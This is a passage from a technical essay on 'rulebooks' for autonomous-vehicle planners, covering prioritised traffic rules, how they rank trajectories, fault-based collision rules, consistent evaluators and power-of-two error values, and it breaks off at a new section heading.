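Most scores need to reach zero once a trajectory is good enough. If a clearance score improved with every extra centimetre, two trajectories would almost never tie on it, and lower-ranked rules would almost never affect the choice. One of Censi and colleagues' clearance scores avoids this by using max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the smallest sideways distance to the obstacle and C₀ is the desired distance. Every trajectory that keeps at least C₀ away scores 0.

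Some rules can never score zero because every trajectory breaks them. Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) use one such rule, "reach goal in 0 time", in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*. They prefer it to "reach the goal in minimum time" because the minimum depends on the situation. Such a rule is harmless at the bottom of a ranking, but any rule below it would matter only when two trajectories took exactly the same time.

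Collin and colleagues also want an outside observer to be able to calculate every score from what happened on the road, without access to the software's internal estimates. The observer can then use the same rulebook to evaluate both a hand-coded planner and a neural network trained on examples.

### From ranked rules to ranked trajectories

Formally, a rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder of priority among them. Censi and colleagues use it to rank trajectories as follows. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse than y, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better. In symbols, where r(x) is the violation score of x on rule r:

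x ≼ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ of strictly higher priority with r′(x) < r′(y).

A gain on one rule can make up for any number of losses on lower-ranked rules. If the rules have a total order, this is lexicographic comparison. If no rule outranks any other, no gain can make up for a loss, so x is at least as good as y only if it does no worse on any rule, which is the comparison behind Pareto optimality. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes rulebooks as a generalization of both.

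A better score on one rule can't offset a worse score on another of equal rank either, because the definition requires the offsetting rule to have strictly higher priority. Marking two rules as equal therefore doesn't yet determine how the planner should trade one against the other.

The resulting ranking of trajectories is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive. It is reflexive because no trajectory does worse than itself. Transitivity is less obvious, and some plausible ranking methods lack it. Suppose a designer ranked trajectories by how many rules they win on, and three trajectories had the scores (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), where lower is better. The first beats the second on two of the three rules, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

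Priorities prevent such cycles. Suppose x ≼ y and y ≼ z, but x does worse than z on some rule. Transitivity requires a higher rule on which x does better than z. On the original rule, either x does worse than y or y does worse than z. Suppose x does worse than y; the other case is similar. Because x ≼ y, x does better than y on some higher rule. If y does no worse than z on that rule, x does better than z on it, as required. Otherwise, because y ≼ z, y does better than z on some still higher rule, and the same check applies to x and y there. Each step moves up the ranking and the rulebook is finite, so the search must end at a rule on which x does better than z.

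Censi and colleagues also prove that two trajectories tie only if they have the same score on every rule. Any other pair is either strictly ranked or incomparable. Wongpiromsarn (2026) points out in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that "optimal" is well defined here because the ranking has no cycles. A choice is optimal if no alternative is strictly better.

### Four trajectories around an obstacle

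In Censi and colleagues' main example, an obstacle stands in the car's lane. Trajectory a ends at the obstacle, and trajectory b passes close to it within the lane. Trajectories c and d cross the lane boundary to stay farther from the obstacle, and d is longer than c. The first three rules have yes/no scores to keep the example simple.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
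|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rulebook puts blockage at the top and path length at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither outranks the other.

Trajectory b is better than a because it does better on blockage, which outranks path length, the only rule on which it does worse. Trajectories c and d are better than a for the same reason, although they also do worse on lane keeping. Trajectory c is better than d because the two differ only in length and c is shorter.

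The rulebook doesn't rank trajectory b against trajectory c. Trajectory c does better on clearance but worse on lane keeping and path length. Clearance outranks path length, but neither clearance nor lane keeping outranks the other, so b and c are incomparable. Trajectories b and d are incomparable for the same reason.

Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues call a solution *rulebook-optimal* if no other available solution is strictly better. Here, b and c are rulebook-optimal. Without priorities, a would be too, because it is the shortest. The agreed priorities are enough to eliminate stopping at the obstacle and taking the needlessly long detour, leaving only the disputed choice between b and c.

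To settle the order, a designer has to rank the two middle rules. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues tested both rankings in the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in its path. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. With clearance first, it crossed the lane boundary.

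The rank of the progress rule matters too. Collin and colleagues consider a similar case with a parked car and three rules in a total order, with clearance first, lane keeping second and reaching the goal last. If the lane is wide enough, the best trajectory moves over and passes the parked car. If it is too narrow, every way past breaks a rule that outranks progress, so the best trajectory stops behind the parked car indefinitely.

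Collin and colleagues call this a logical consequence of the specification. A developer who doesn't want it can change either the priorities or the scores. They suggest, for example, making the desired clearance depend on speed. If half a metre is enough at walking pace, the car may be able to creep past inside its lane without violating clearance or lane keeping. It would then rank above the car that never arrives.

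Researchers disagree about whether one ranking can serve every scenario. Collin and colleagues present a rulebook as a fixed set of preferences. Chang and colleagues think some priorities should change with the scenario. If a car's brakes are weak, for instance, they would give more importance to the rules about keeping a distance. But a designer could keep the ranking fixed and increase the desired distance for a car with weak brakes. Designers can build many exceptions into the scores this way, which keeps the ranking short but makes the scores harder for an outsider to check.

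### Three edits that preserve earlier preferences

Censi and colleagues expect people to write a rulebook in stages. They identify three edits that never reverse a strict preference.

*Priority refinement* adds a priority between rules that were unranked, such as lane keeping and clearance in the obstacle example.

*Rule aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one. The new score must get strictly worse whenever one of the old scores gets worse and the others don't improve. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition, but taking the larger of two scores does not. For example, a trajectory that scores 1 and 0 is strictly better than one that scores 1 and 1, but the larger score is 1 for both.

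A rulebook can therefore include weights, but only between rules that the designer is willing to trade against each other. In the obstacle example, the designer could rank lane keeping and clearance as equal and add their weighted scores. If clearance has the larger weight, c wins. If the weights are equal, b, c and d tie on the merged rule, and b wins because it is the shortest of the three. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues merged a rule against changing lanes close to an intersection with a rule against sharp turning, and the planned path changed with the weight on turning.

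*Rule augmentation* adds a new rule below all the others.

By the theorem, if x was strictly better than y before any of these edits, it is still strictly better afterwards. When the edit adds a rule at the bottom, this holds because x already does better than y on at least one existing rule, which outranks the new rule and so outweighs any loss on it. The new rule can still break a tie between two trajectories that were previously equal.

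Inserting a rule higher in the ranking can reverse a preference. Suppose c is strictly better than the longer detour d, but d is gentler for the passengers, and the designer adds a comfort rule. If comfort goes above path length, d becomes better than c. If the designer leaves comfort and path length unranked against each other, c and d become incomparable. Only putting comfort at the bottom guarantees that c remains better.

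The theorem is most useful for adding low-priority rules. If engineers find late in development that they need another safety rule, it probably belongs near the top of the ranking, and they will have to recheck the preferences they had already approved.

The order in which people add rules also matters. Censi and colleagues imagine a base rulebook of rules that apply everywhere, with regional additions such as which side of the road to drive on. If the base already included comfort, augmentation would rank the side-of-the-road rule below it. A base rulebook can therefore contain only rules that should outrank everything added later.

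### Separating collisions by fault

Censi and colleagues also use a rulebook to distinguish collisions that are the car's fault from those that others cause. In their experiment, they gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was driving correctly in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

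Censi and colleagues considered a car that meets a vehicle driving the wrong way in its lane. They first used a single collision rule, scored by the car's speed at impact. Under this rule, the best trajectory swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because swerving gave the car more distance to brake. They then split the rule in two and gave avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. With this ranking, the best trajectory stayed in the lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

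On these figures, the car would hit the wrong-way vehicle at about 4.1 m/s. If swerving gave it one more metre, it would hit the other vehicle at about 3.4 m/s. Ranking fault first therefore leads to a somewhat harder crash here. In principle it could lead to a much harder one, because no reduction in the severity of a blameless crash can make up for even a slight at-fault one. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues is less extreme because it only partly discounts risks to people who caused them.

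Censi and colleagues say that their example fully captures responsibility-sensitive safety, a model that defines road users' responsibilities when there is a risk of collision. Collin and colleagues note that this model, unlike a rulebook, has no way to resolve conflicts between traffic laws or other requirements.

The three permitted edits exclude splitting a rule because a split can reverse a strict preference, as it did in the experiment. If a regulation scored all collisions together by impact speed, a developer could not later put at-fault collisions first without contradicting it. If the regulation instead listed at-fault collisions and other collisions as two unranked rules, the developer could rank them either way. Regulators would therefore need to decide early whether fault matters, even if they don't want to say how much.

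### Who writes which part

NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups and including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They regarded only human safety's place at the top as settled and the order of the other groups as open to discussion.

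Under the rulebooks proposal, national or global regulations would set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Developers would decide only the remaining rules and priorities, as implementation details, adding to the rulebook until it had a total order for the planner to use. Collin and colleagues point out that Singapore's technical reference on autonomous vehicles already advises a hierarchy of rules for cases where laws conflict.

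Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli returned to the formalism in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Slutsky gives an example of how lawmakers and manufacturers could divide the work of ranking rules. A law might make avoiding harm to humans or property the top priority, but not say whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the curb. Each manufacturer could then choose how to rank those two goals, as long as both stayed below avoiding harm.

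Under the refinement theorem, if a manufacturer uses only the three permitted edits, every strict preference in the official rulebook also holds in the manufacturer's version. An investigator could therefore check whether the car could have taken a trajectory that the official rulebook ranks strictly above the one it took, without knowing how the company completed the rulebook. Wongpiromsarn told the university that this is especially useful for analysis after an incident.

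The 2026 article also concerns planning, which the 2019 paper treated as a black box. According to Iowa State University, it shows that a rulebook can express logical requirements, optimization goals and constraints in one framework, and its algorithms outperformed standard planning methods in situations where those methods fail. For example, designers may divide requirements into hard constraints, which the car must never break, and soft ones. If a pedestrian steps out and every option risks a collision, no option satisfies the hard constraint, and the method can't identify the least bad one. A rulebook ranks violations instead of forbidding them, so it never makes a situation unsolvable.

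Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* supports a similar division of labour, in which all manufacturers follow an agreed set of prioritized principles but each has its own driving style. However, it also says that Aptiv's team defined the foundational rules, which could then guide public officials. This differs considerably from settling the priorities first through public debate, and Aptiv has a commercial interest in regulators adopting its structure.

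Fixing the priorities would also not be enough, because a manufacturer could change the outcome by changing the scores. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the desired clearance, C₀, from data so that the car can adapt to local driving habits. If drivers in some city pass very close to obstacles, the learned value may be so small that trajectory b no longer violates the clearance rule. Trajectory b then beats c even though clearance still outranks lane keeping. A regulator who cares about that ranking would have to specify the scores as well, or at least limit them.

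### Whether the gaps are a defect

Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a preorder of rules "does not admit well-defined car behavior", because it is designed to leave open how the car will follow the rules. They add that Censi and colleagues' approach can't guarantee correct behaviour without explicit assumptions about how other road users, including drivers who evade the law, will behave.

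The complaint about other road users is valid for the original formalism, which ranks complete outcomes, including what everyone else does. A planner doesn't know those outcomes in advance. Wongpiromsarn later extended the rankings to uncertain outcomes in risk-aware rulebooks, but a car still needs some model of other road users to estimate the risks.

Censi and colleagues intend the gaps in the ranking. They follow the maxim "good specifications specify little" and want to leave the implementation free where the specification has no preference. Wongpiromsarn relies on the result that any rulebook can be refined to a total order without contradicting any of its preferences, and that the best choice under the total order is also optimal under the original rulebook. A developer can therefore always fill the gaps before the car drives.

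Phan-Minh and colleagues are nevertheless right that the shared specification doesn't determine what a car will do. Two manufacturers could complete it in opposite ways, so that one car squeezes past the obstacle and the other crosses the line. The objection is weaker against a finished car, provided that the developer has completed the ranking. If the developer leaves the choice between b and c to the planner, the result may depend on something arbitrary, such as which trajectory the planner computed first. The planner might even switch between the two as the car approaches the obstacle.

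Leaving gaps in the ranking also makes some planning problems harder. Software may have to find every rulebook-optimal route through a network, and the number of these routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues reduce the work with an algorithm that returns a smaller set, in which every optimal route has an approximate match within a chosen tolerance. In their tests, it was more than a hundred times faster than existing methods.

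Two rules can be unranked because the choice between them is unimportant, because people disagree about it, or because nobody has thought about it yet, and a rulebook represents all three cases in the same way. Censi and colleagues describe the unranked pairs in their obstacle example as details "that we do not care about". The people who write the specification may not care, but a cyclist beside the obstacle or a driver in the oncoming lane probably does care whether the car chooses b or c. Leaving the choice to the manufacturer is reasonable if the choice is unimportant, but much less reasonable if the public is divided over it.

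## Consistent evaluators: from a partial ranking to a weak order

Phan-Minh and colleagues, who objected that rulebooks leave a car's behaviour undefined, also proposed a way to fill the gaps. The designer still states only some of the priorities, but a function called a *consistent evaluator* then compares every possible outcome with every other. If the stated priorities pass a certain test, five conditions determine the whole ranking of outcomes, so the designer doesn't choose the function. Otherwise, no consistent evaluator exists.

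The method uses *properties*, which a car either satisfies or doesn't. Phan-Minh and colleagues assume that the car has an "oracle", a prediction system that lists the properties each available action would satisfy. Choosing an action then means choosing between sets of properties. They also require that satisfying one property never guarantees satisfying another. This rules out using "no collision" and "at least a metre from everything" together, because a car that stays a metre from everything also avoids a collision.

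### Why ranking single properties is not enough

Suppose a designer ranks safety above lawfulness and lawfulness above comfort. One manoeuvre is safe but neither lawful nor comfortable, and another is lawful and comfortable but not safe. Safety outranks each of the other two properties, but this ranking doesn't determine whether safety outranks both together.

Unranked pairs add to the difficulty. Phan-Minh and colleagues give an example with five properties, which for a car could be called safety, comfort, lawfulness, fuel efficiency and courtesy. Safety ranks above comfort and lawfulness, lawfulness ranks above fuel efficiency and courtesy, and the designer has ranked nothing else. The car can take an action that is safe, comfortable and fuel-efficient, or one that is safe, comfortable and courteous. The priorities don't identify the better action, because the designer hasn't ranked fuel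 efficiency against courtesy.

Phan-Minh and colleagues want to remove all this ambiguity, but they don't ask for a total order on the sets. Six properties form 64 possible sets, and the 19 rules that Chang and colleagues formalized would form 524,288. A total order would require a manufacturer to say which of any two sets is strictly better, and often there is no reason to. A weak order allows ties, and a planner can take either of two tied actions.

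### The five conditions

Let f(A) be the value of a set of properties A, and f(p) the value of the set that contains only the property p. Higher values are better, unlike with violation scores. The notation p ≺ q means that p ranks below q. A consistent evaluator is a function f, with values in some total order, that meets these conditions:

1. *Every property counts.* If A is not empty, f(∅) < f(A). A car that manages only a comfortable ride does better than one that satisfies nothing.
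2. *Equal properties cancel.* If p is in A, q is in B and f(p) = f(q), then f(A) ≤ f(B) implies f(A − {p}) ≤ f(B − {q}). When two manoeuvres are both safe, for example, a designer can cross safety off both lists and compare what is left.
3. *The most valuable property decides.* If no property in A has the same value as any property in B, and the most valuable one in A is worth less than the most valuable one in B, then f(A) < f(B). If getting out of a deadlock is worth more than comfort and more than courtesy, it is also worth more than both together.
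4. *Stated priorities hold.* If p ≺ q, then f(p) < f(q). If safety ranks above lawfulness, an action that is only safe beats an action that is only lawful.
5. *Impartiality.* If p and q are unranked and f(p) < f(q), there must be a property s with p ≺ s and f(s) = f(q), and a property t with t ≺ q and f(t) = f(p). An evaluator may not value lawfulness above courtesy merely because its author cares more about the law.

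The cancellation condition implies that swapping a property for another of equal value never changes the value of a set. Suppose comfort and courtesy have the same value, and compare the set {safety, comfort, courtesy} with itself. Removing comfort from one copy and courtesy from the other gives f({safety, courtesy}) ≤ f({safety, comfort}). Switching the two removals gives the reverse inequality, so the two smaller sets have the same value. The evaluation therefore depends only on how many properties of each value the car satisfies.

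Impartiality is the least familiar of the conditions. Suppose a designer ranks lawfulness above comfort and clearance above courtesy, and states nothing else. Under this condition, an evaluator can't place clearance above lawfulness, because no property ranks above lawfulness to justify it. By the same argument, it can't place lawfulness above clearance, so the two are equal. Comfort and courtesy are also equal, because nothing ranks below either of them.

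But lawfulness ends up strictly above courtesy, although the designer never compared them. The condition permits this because clearance, which has the same value as lawfulness, ranks above courtesy, and comfort, which has the same value as courtesy, ranks below lawfulness. In effect, the evaluator matches the two lists by position. A designer who kept the lists separate because they seemed to have no common measure may not welcome this. Whether unranked properties should count as equal at all is a separate question.

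### Counting by rank

An evaluator that meets all five conditions is easy to compute. Phan-Minh and colleagues call it W. It sorts the properties into ranks, counts how many the car satisfies in each rank, and writes the counts in order from the highest rank to the lowest:

W(A) = [number satisfied in the top rank, …, number satisfied in the bottom rank].

The better of two sets is the one with the higher count at the first rank, from the top down, where their counts differ.

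In the paper's main example, safety is in the top rank, lawfulness and no deadlock are in the middle, and fuel efficiency, comfort and courtesy are at the bottom. Action α satisfies safety, no deadlock and fuel efficiency, so it scores [1,1,1]. Action β satisfies safety, comfort and courtesy, so it scores [1,0,2]. Both satisfy one property in the top rank, but α satisfies one in the middle rank and β satisfies none, so α is better regardless of the bottom rank. Even an action that satisfied safety and all three bottom-rank properties, scoring [1,0,3], would rank below one that satisfied only safety and no deadlock, scoring [1,1,0].

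These ranks sort the 64 possible sets into 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 levels, which means many sets tie. For instance, being safe and lawful ties with being safe and free of deadlock.

There are no ties if every rank contains a single property. Phan-Minh and colleagues work through a ranking with lawfulness (L) at the bottom, no deadlock (ND) above it and safety (S) at the top. From worst to best, W orders the eight sets as follows:

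| Properties satisfied | W |
|---|---|
| None | [0,0,0] |
| L | [0,0,1] |
| ND | [0,1,0] |
| ND, L | [0,1,1] |
| S | [1,0,0] |
| S, L | [1,0,1] |
| S, ND | [1,1,0] |
| S, ND, L | [1,1,1] |

A car stuck behind a stalled van can therefore cross a solid line to get past if crossing is safe, because {S, ND} ranks above {S, L}. The car should also break the law when that is the only way to stay safe.

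The list in the paper leaves out the empty set and {ND, L}. The second belongs between {ND} and {S}, because it has more than {ND} but lacks the top property, S. A poster by Phan-Minh and colleagues lists all eight sets but puts {ND, L} above {S}, which contradicts both W and the third condition. Under that ordering, a car would keep moving, obey the law and crash instead of stopping safely in an unlawful place.

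W also applies to the fallen rider. Suppose avoiding a collision is in the top rank, lane keeping and comfort are both in the rank below, and comfort means braking at no more than 3 m/s². On the dry road, the swerve satisfies comfort but not lane keeping, while firm and hard braking satisfy lane keeping but not comfort. All three score [1,1], so W ranks them as equal, whereas a rulebook leaves the swerve incomparable with the other two.

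### When an evaluator exists, and why there is only one

A *chain* is a set of properties in which every pair is ranked, and an *antichain* is a set in which no pair is ranked. Either is *maximal* if adding any other property would violate its definition. Phan-Minh and colleagues prove that a finite partial order has a consistent evaluator exactly when its properties can be divided into N maximal antichains, the antichains can be ordered in a way that respects the stated priorities, and every property lies on a maximal chain of length N. Such a chain therefore contains one property from each antichain.

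To see why this is necessary, take an evaluator and group the properties by value. No group can contain two properties ranked relative to each other, because the evaluator would have to value them differently. Now take any property p below the top group and any property q in the next group up. Either q ranks above p, or the two are unranked and, by impartiality, another property in q's group ranks above p. So every property below the top group has a superior in the next group up. By the same reasoning, every property above the bottom group has an inferior in the next group down. Following these links up and down from any property gives a chain through all the groups. Conversely, if suitable antichains exist, W meets all five conditions when they are used as its ranks.

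The ranks are also unique. If a property were third from the bottom under one valid division into N ranks and fifth from the bottom under another, it would have a chain of four properties below it and a chain of N − 3 above it. Together with the property itself, these would form a chain of N + 2. But each rank is an antichain, which can contain at most one member of any chain, so N ranks can't contain a chain longer than N.

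It follows that all consistent evaluators for the same priorities rank the sets identically. They give single properties the same ranks. Under every evaluator, two sets can be compared by cancelling properties of equal rank, one from each set, until the sets have no rank in common. The highest-ranked property left then determines their order, or the sets tie if none is left. W is therefore the only ranking of the sets that the five conditions allow, however it is computed.

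This result is stronger than what a designer gets from weighted scores, which allow any positive weights. But it holds only for someone who accepts the conditions, and impartiality in particular is open to dispute.

### The smallest ranking that fails

Suppose a designer ranks avoiding a collision above lane keeping but hasn't decided where comfort belongs. Comfort isn't ranked above or below either requirement, so nothing justifies giving it a different value from either. A consistent evaluator would have to assign comfort the same value as both, while assigning avoiding a collision a higher value than lane keeping. These conditions contradict each other, so no consistent evaluator exists.

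One more comparison solves the problem, but the result depends on which one the designer adds. Adding that comfort ranks below avoiding a collision makes comfort equal to lane keeping. Adding only that comfort ranks above lane keeping makes it equal to avoiding a collision, and W then ranks rolling smoothly into the rider as no worse than stopping sharply in front of him.

The five-property example that Phan-Minh and colleagues use to introduce the problem also has no consistent evaluator. Comfort ranks below safety and has nothing beneath it, so the longest chain containing comfort has two members, while fuel efficiency, lawfulness and safety form a chain of three. Of the 19 partial orders on three properties, 6 have no consistent evaluator. On four properties, by a direct count, 108 of the 219 have none.

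Phan-Minh and colleagues offer what they regard as an easier test. They call a partial order a *specification structure* if it is graded, which means that each property can have a whole-number rank such that:

- a property always has a higher rank than the properties below it,
- a property directly above another has a rank exactly one higher,
- a property with nothing below it has rank 0.

The paper's corollary that every specification structure has a consistent evaluator is wrong as written. In the failing example, lane keeping can have rank 0, avoiding a collision rank 1 and comfort rank 0, which meets all three requirements.

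The error comes from a lemma that a partial order is graded if and only if all its maximal chains have the same length. In the example, comfort alone is a maximal chain of length 1, while lane keeping and avoiding a collision form one of length 2. The appendix doesn't prove the lemma, and its instructions for adding properties assume chains of equal length. Having maximal chains of equal length is a stronger condition than being graded, and it is evidently the one the paper needs. The corollary is true under that condition.

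The repair is simple, but a programmer who relied on the printed definition might not notice the problem. Software could compute W from the ranks 1, 0 and 0 without reporting an error, and would rank comfort and lane keeping equally even though the designer had not specified how the two compare.

Equal chain lengths are sufficient but not necessary for an evaluator to exist. For example, a designer might have two separate chains of three properties and also rank the top of one directly above the bottom of the other. This shortcut creates a maximal chain of only two properties, but every property still lies on a chain of three, so W exists. Phan-Minh and colleagues show that removing such shortcuts makes the order graded without changing W's ranking.

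### Powers of two

Another way to turn any rulebook's partial priorities into a weak order is to give each drive an *error value*. Chang, Xu and colleagues introduced this measure in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* for testing cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. Each rule gets the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of lower-priority rules. A drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks, so lower is better.

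Chang and colleagues illustrate this in the ScenicRules paper with four rules weighted 8, 4, 1 and 1. "No collision" ranks highest and "right clearance" is one of the two lowest, so a drive that breaks both has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

Breaking a rule always adds more to the error value than breaking every rule below it. Take a rule with m rules below it, which weighs 2ᵐ, and list those m rules so that each comes after any that rank below it. The first has no rules below it and weighs 1, the second has at most one and weighs at most 2, the third weighs at most 4, and so on. Together they weigh at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1, one less than the rule above them. So if a rulebook with yes-or-no scores ranks one drive strictly above another, the higher-ranked drive also has a lower error value.

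When the rulebook doesn't rank two rules against each other, the error value ranks them by counting what is beneath each one. In the example that has no consistent evaluator, avoiding a collision weighs 2, and lane keeping and comfort weigh 1 each, so the method ranks comfort below avoiding a collision. That ranking is sensible here, but the method produces it only because avoiding a collision has a rule beneath it and comfort doesn't, which has little to do with how much either matters.

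The count also depends on how detailed the rulebook is. Suppose comfort is the only rule below lane keeping, so that lane keeping weighs 2, and three courtesy rules that nobody has ranked against either of them weigh 1 each. If the car must break either lane keeping or all three courtesy rules, it breaks lane keeping. Suppose an engineer then replaces comfort with separate rules for jerk, acceleration along the road and sideways acceleration, as Chang and colleagues do in their list. Lane keeping now weighs 8, so the car breaks the three courtesy rules instead, even though nobody has changed their mind about courtesy or lane keeping.

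The error value and W agree whenever every property in a rank outranks every property in the ranks below. Otherwise they can differ, even when W exists. In the example with lawfulness above comfort and clearance above courtesy, lawfulness and clearance each have weight 2, and comfort and courtesy each have weight 1. Breaking lawfulness alone has an error value of 2, the same as breaking both comfort and courtesy. W ranks breaking comfort and courtesy as better, because that satisfies both properties in the top rank.

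Chang and colleagues use the error value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to measure how badly two driving programs did in simulation. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, a planner with hand-written rules broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs, and one trained by reinforcement learning did so in 96.9%. Their average error values were close, at 0.127 and 0.134, presumably because many of the trained planner's extra failures involved low-ranked rules. In scenarios modelled on real collision reports, again without pedestrians or cyclists, the hand-written planner did worse, averaging 0.470 against the trained planner's 0.252.

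These averages depend on the size of the numbers as well as their order. If the rules are in a total order, each weighs twice as much as the next, so breaking the top rule in one drive adds as much to the average as breaking the second rule in two drives. Within a single drive, each broken rule counts only once, and the powers of two ensure that breaking lower rules never adds up to breaking a higher one. Averaged across many drives, the error value is an ordinary weighted score, and nobody chose its exchange rates between rules.

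A tester may not need a weak order, because a tester can keep many bad outcomes, while a planner has to choose one action. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, also search simulations for situations in which a car breaks its rules, but they keep the rulebook's partial order. If two failures are incomparable, the search keeps both and looks for more like each. In one test, the car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other vehicles. The search found a situation that broke all five requirements when they were prioritised, and one that broke four when they were not. When the researchers merged the requirements into a single one that failed only if all five did, a standard search method found nothing.

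### What the counts depend on

W gives every property in a rank equal weight, so its results depend on how the designer divides the requirements into properties. Suppose the top rank contains three properties: no collision with pedestrians, no collision with vehicles, and staying on the road. If the car can either hit a pedestrian, or leave the road and hit a parked car, W ranks hitting the pedestrian as the better option because it breaks one property instead of two. If the designer had written the last two properties as one, the options would tie in the top rank. The requirement that no property guarantees another doesn't prevent the designer from listing them separately, since a car can leave the road without hitting a vehicle and hit a vehicle without leaving the road.

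Most designers would presumably fix this by putting pedestrians in a higher rank of their own. Splitting a property can't change a comparison that a higher rank has already decided. But the designer has to notice every case where counting within a rank gives the wrong answer, and with 19 rules there may be many.

Because the properties are yes-or-no, W also doesn't account for severity. Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and hit an obstacle at 10 m/s, or cross a solid line and hit it at 2 m/s. Both actions violate safety, so the lower-ranked properties determine their order. If the actions are otherwise alike, W ranks staying in the lane higher because it is lawful, even though the car hits the obstacle faster.

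A designer could bring severity back by adding a property such as "no impact above 5 m/s" and ranking it above "no impact". W can process this ranking, but a car that has no impact also has no impact above 5 m/s, so the properties no longer meet the independence requirement. Each threshold also creates a new discontinuity, separating impacts at 4.9 and 5.1 m/s while grouping those at 5.1 and 20 m/s together.

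Later additions can also cause problems. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest that a governing body might impose a basic structure, such as the chain of lawfulness, no deadlock and safety, and let manufacturers refine it. They count an addition as proper if all maximal chains still have the same length. Suppose a manufacturer adds comfort and fuel efficiency beside lawfulness, below no deadlock. This addition is proper because every maximal chain still has three members. But consider two cars that are both safe and free of deadlock. One that obeys the law but is neither comfortable nor fuel-efficient scores [1,1,1], and one that breaks the law for a smoother and more economical ride scores [1,1,2]. The second car now ranks higher, which reverses the governing body's original ranking.

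New comparisons can have the same effect. In the six-property example, an action that is safe, lawful and fuel-efficient scores [1,1,1] and ranks above one that is safe and free of deadlock, which scores [1,1,0]. If a designer later decides that freedom from deadlock outranks lawfulness, the order reverses. A rulebook would have left the two actions incomparable until someone ranked those properties, so the new priority would not have contradicted an earlier ranking. Adding properties only below all the existing ones does not reverse existing rankings under either method.

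### Older versions of the same idea

If a designer ranks none of the properties, impartiality makes them all equal, and W counts how many the car satisfies. Economists know this rule from a 1990 paper by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. They required that all sets with one option be equal, that two options be better than one, and that adding the same new option to two sets never change their order. They proved that only counting the options meets all three conditions.

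Many economists doubt the conditions for this reason. A choice between a red car and a blue car seems to offer less freedom than a choice between a car and a train, even though both offer two options. The same objection applies to W when comfort is split into several near-duplicate properties.

Computer scientists developed the version with ranks to reason from contradictory information. They sort statements into layers by reliability and look for the best set that contains no contradiction. In a method that Salem Benferhat and colleagues described in 1993, one set is better than another if it keeps more statements in the highest layer where their counts differ. W makes the same comparison. An earlier method by Gerhard Brewka compares the statements themselves. At the highest layer where two sets differ, one is better only if it keeps every statement the other keeps and at least one more.

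A rulebook with yes-or-no scores and its rules in ranks works like Brewka's method. Dividing comfort into two properties gives it no advantage over fuel efficiency in such a rulebook, because a car that satisfies only comfort and one that satisfies only fuel efficiency remain incomparable however many parts comfort has. Choosing between a rulebook and W therefore partly means choosing whether to leave some pairs unranked or rank them by the number of entries in a list.

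### The evaluator in simulated traffic

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) built the evaluator into a protocol for simulated cars on a grid of streets. Each car has ten properties arranged in tiers, with safety and traffic rules at the top. Properties on the same tier are not ranked against each other. At every step, each car uses the evaluator to choose its intended action. If that action conflicts with another car's, further rules determine which car goes first, with priority for the one that has been held up longest.

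Cai and colleagues leave one safety property, dynamic safety, out of the evaluator used to choose a car's intended action. Dynamic safety covers collisions with other moving cars, and if the evaluator included it, a car would never propose a lane change. The protocol instead applies it afterwards as a veto outside the ranking, and a car may change lanes only if it passes this check.

The proof that cars following the protocol never collide also uses the evaluator. Each car always has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. If the backup plan satisfies every property in the top two tiers, the evaluator ranks it above any action that fails any of those properties. The action it selects must therefore satisfy them all.

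This step relies only on the fact that a full score in the top tiers beats a partial one. Splitting a property in two or replacing W with the powers of two would not affect it. The contentious part of W, how it trades one failure against another within a rank, matters only when no action satisfies everything at the top. That situation never arises in the proof, which assumes that every car starts with a safe backup plan and follows the protocol. Cai and colleagues also leave pedestrians and cyclists for future work, so their model excludes cases such as a rider falling off a scooter in front of a car.

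## Whether incomparable objectives may be treated as equal

When nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance, a consistent evaluator may give the two the same value, while a rulebook leaves them unranked. Equal values are convenient for a planner, which has to pick something, but the claim that the two objectives are equal can be false. Philosophers have debated for decades whether one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, mostly using examples such as careers and artists.

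### Values without a common unit

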